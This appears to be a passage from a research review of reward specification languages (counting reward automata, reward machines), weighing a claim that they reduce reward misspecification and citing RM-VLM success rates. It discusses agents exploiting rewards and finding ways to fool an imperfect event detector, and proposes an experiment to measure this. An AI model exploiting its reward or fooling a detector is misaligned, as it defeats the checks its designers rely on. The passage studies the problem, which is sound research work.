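Donnelly and colleagues argue that their language helps reduce reward misspecification because it lets designers define tasks more precisely. This is clearly true when the designer would otherwise have to use a proxy. For example, a designer who can write "exactly as often" doesn't need to approximate that condition by rewarding each visit to C with a point.

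But even when a language can express the correct rule, the designer may still write the wrong one, as the reversed formula shows. A more expressive language also allows more kinds of mistakes, and a second counter makes automatic checks harder. No reward language can make a detector reliable. The claim seems right about goals that a simpler language can't express, but there is little evidence that it holds for misspecification in general.

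The papers that introduced counting reward automata, pushdown reward machines and RML reward machines measured returns, success rates and learning speed, but not how often agents exploit the reward. No study appears to have trained the same agent with and without a counter in the reward and compared the rates of exploitation.

The closest comparison is probably in *RM-VLM*, which compared using a reward machine with having the vision-language model judge the whole task. On the task of visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in order, agents with a reward machine succeeded every time. Agents rewarded by the model's judgement of overall progress succeeded 31% of the time, and those rewarded by its judgement of success 14%, although both had recurrent policies. *RM-VLM* doesn't report whether the failures were exploits or the result of a poor learning signal. The agents also learned from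 a fixed set of recorded episodes, so they couldn't try out new ways to fool the detector.

An experiment on exploits would have to let the agents explore, score them on the true events, and use an imperfect detector. With a perfect detector and correct rules, an agent never receives the reward with a counter for the wrong number of visits, so the experiment would only confirm what has already been proved.
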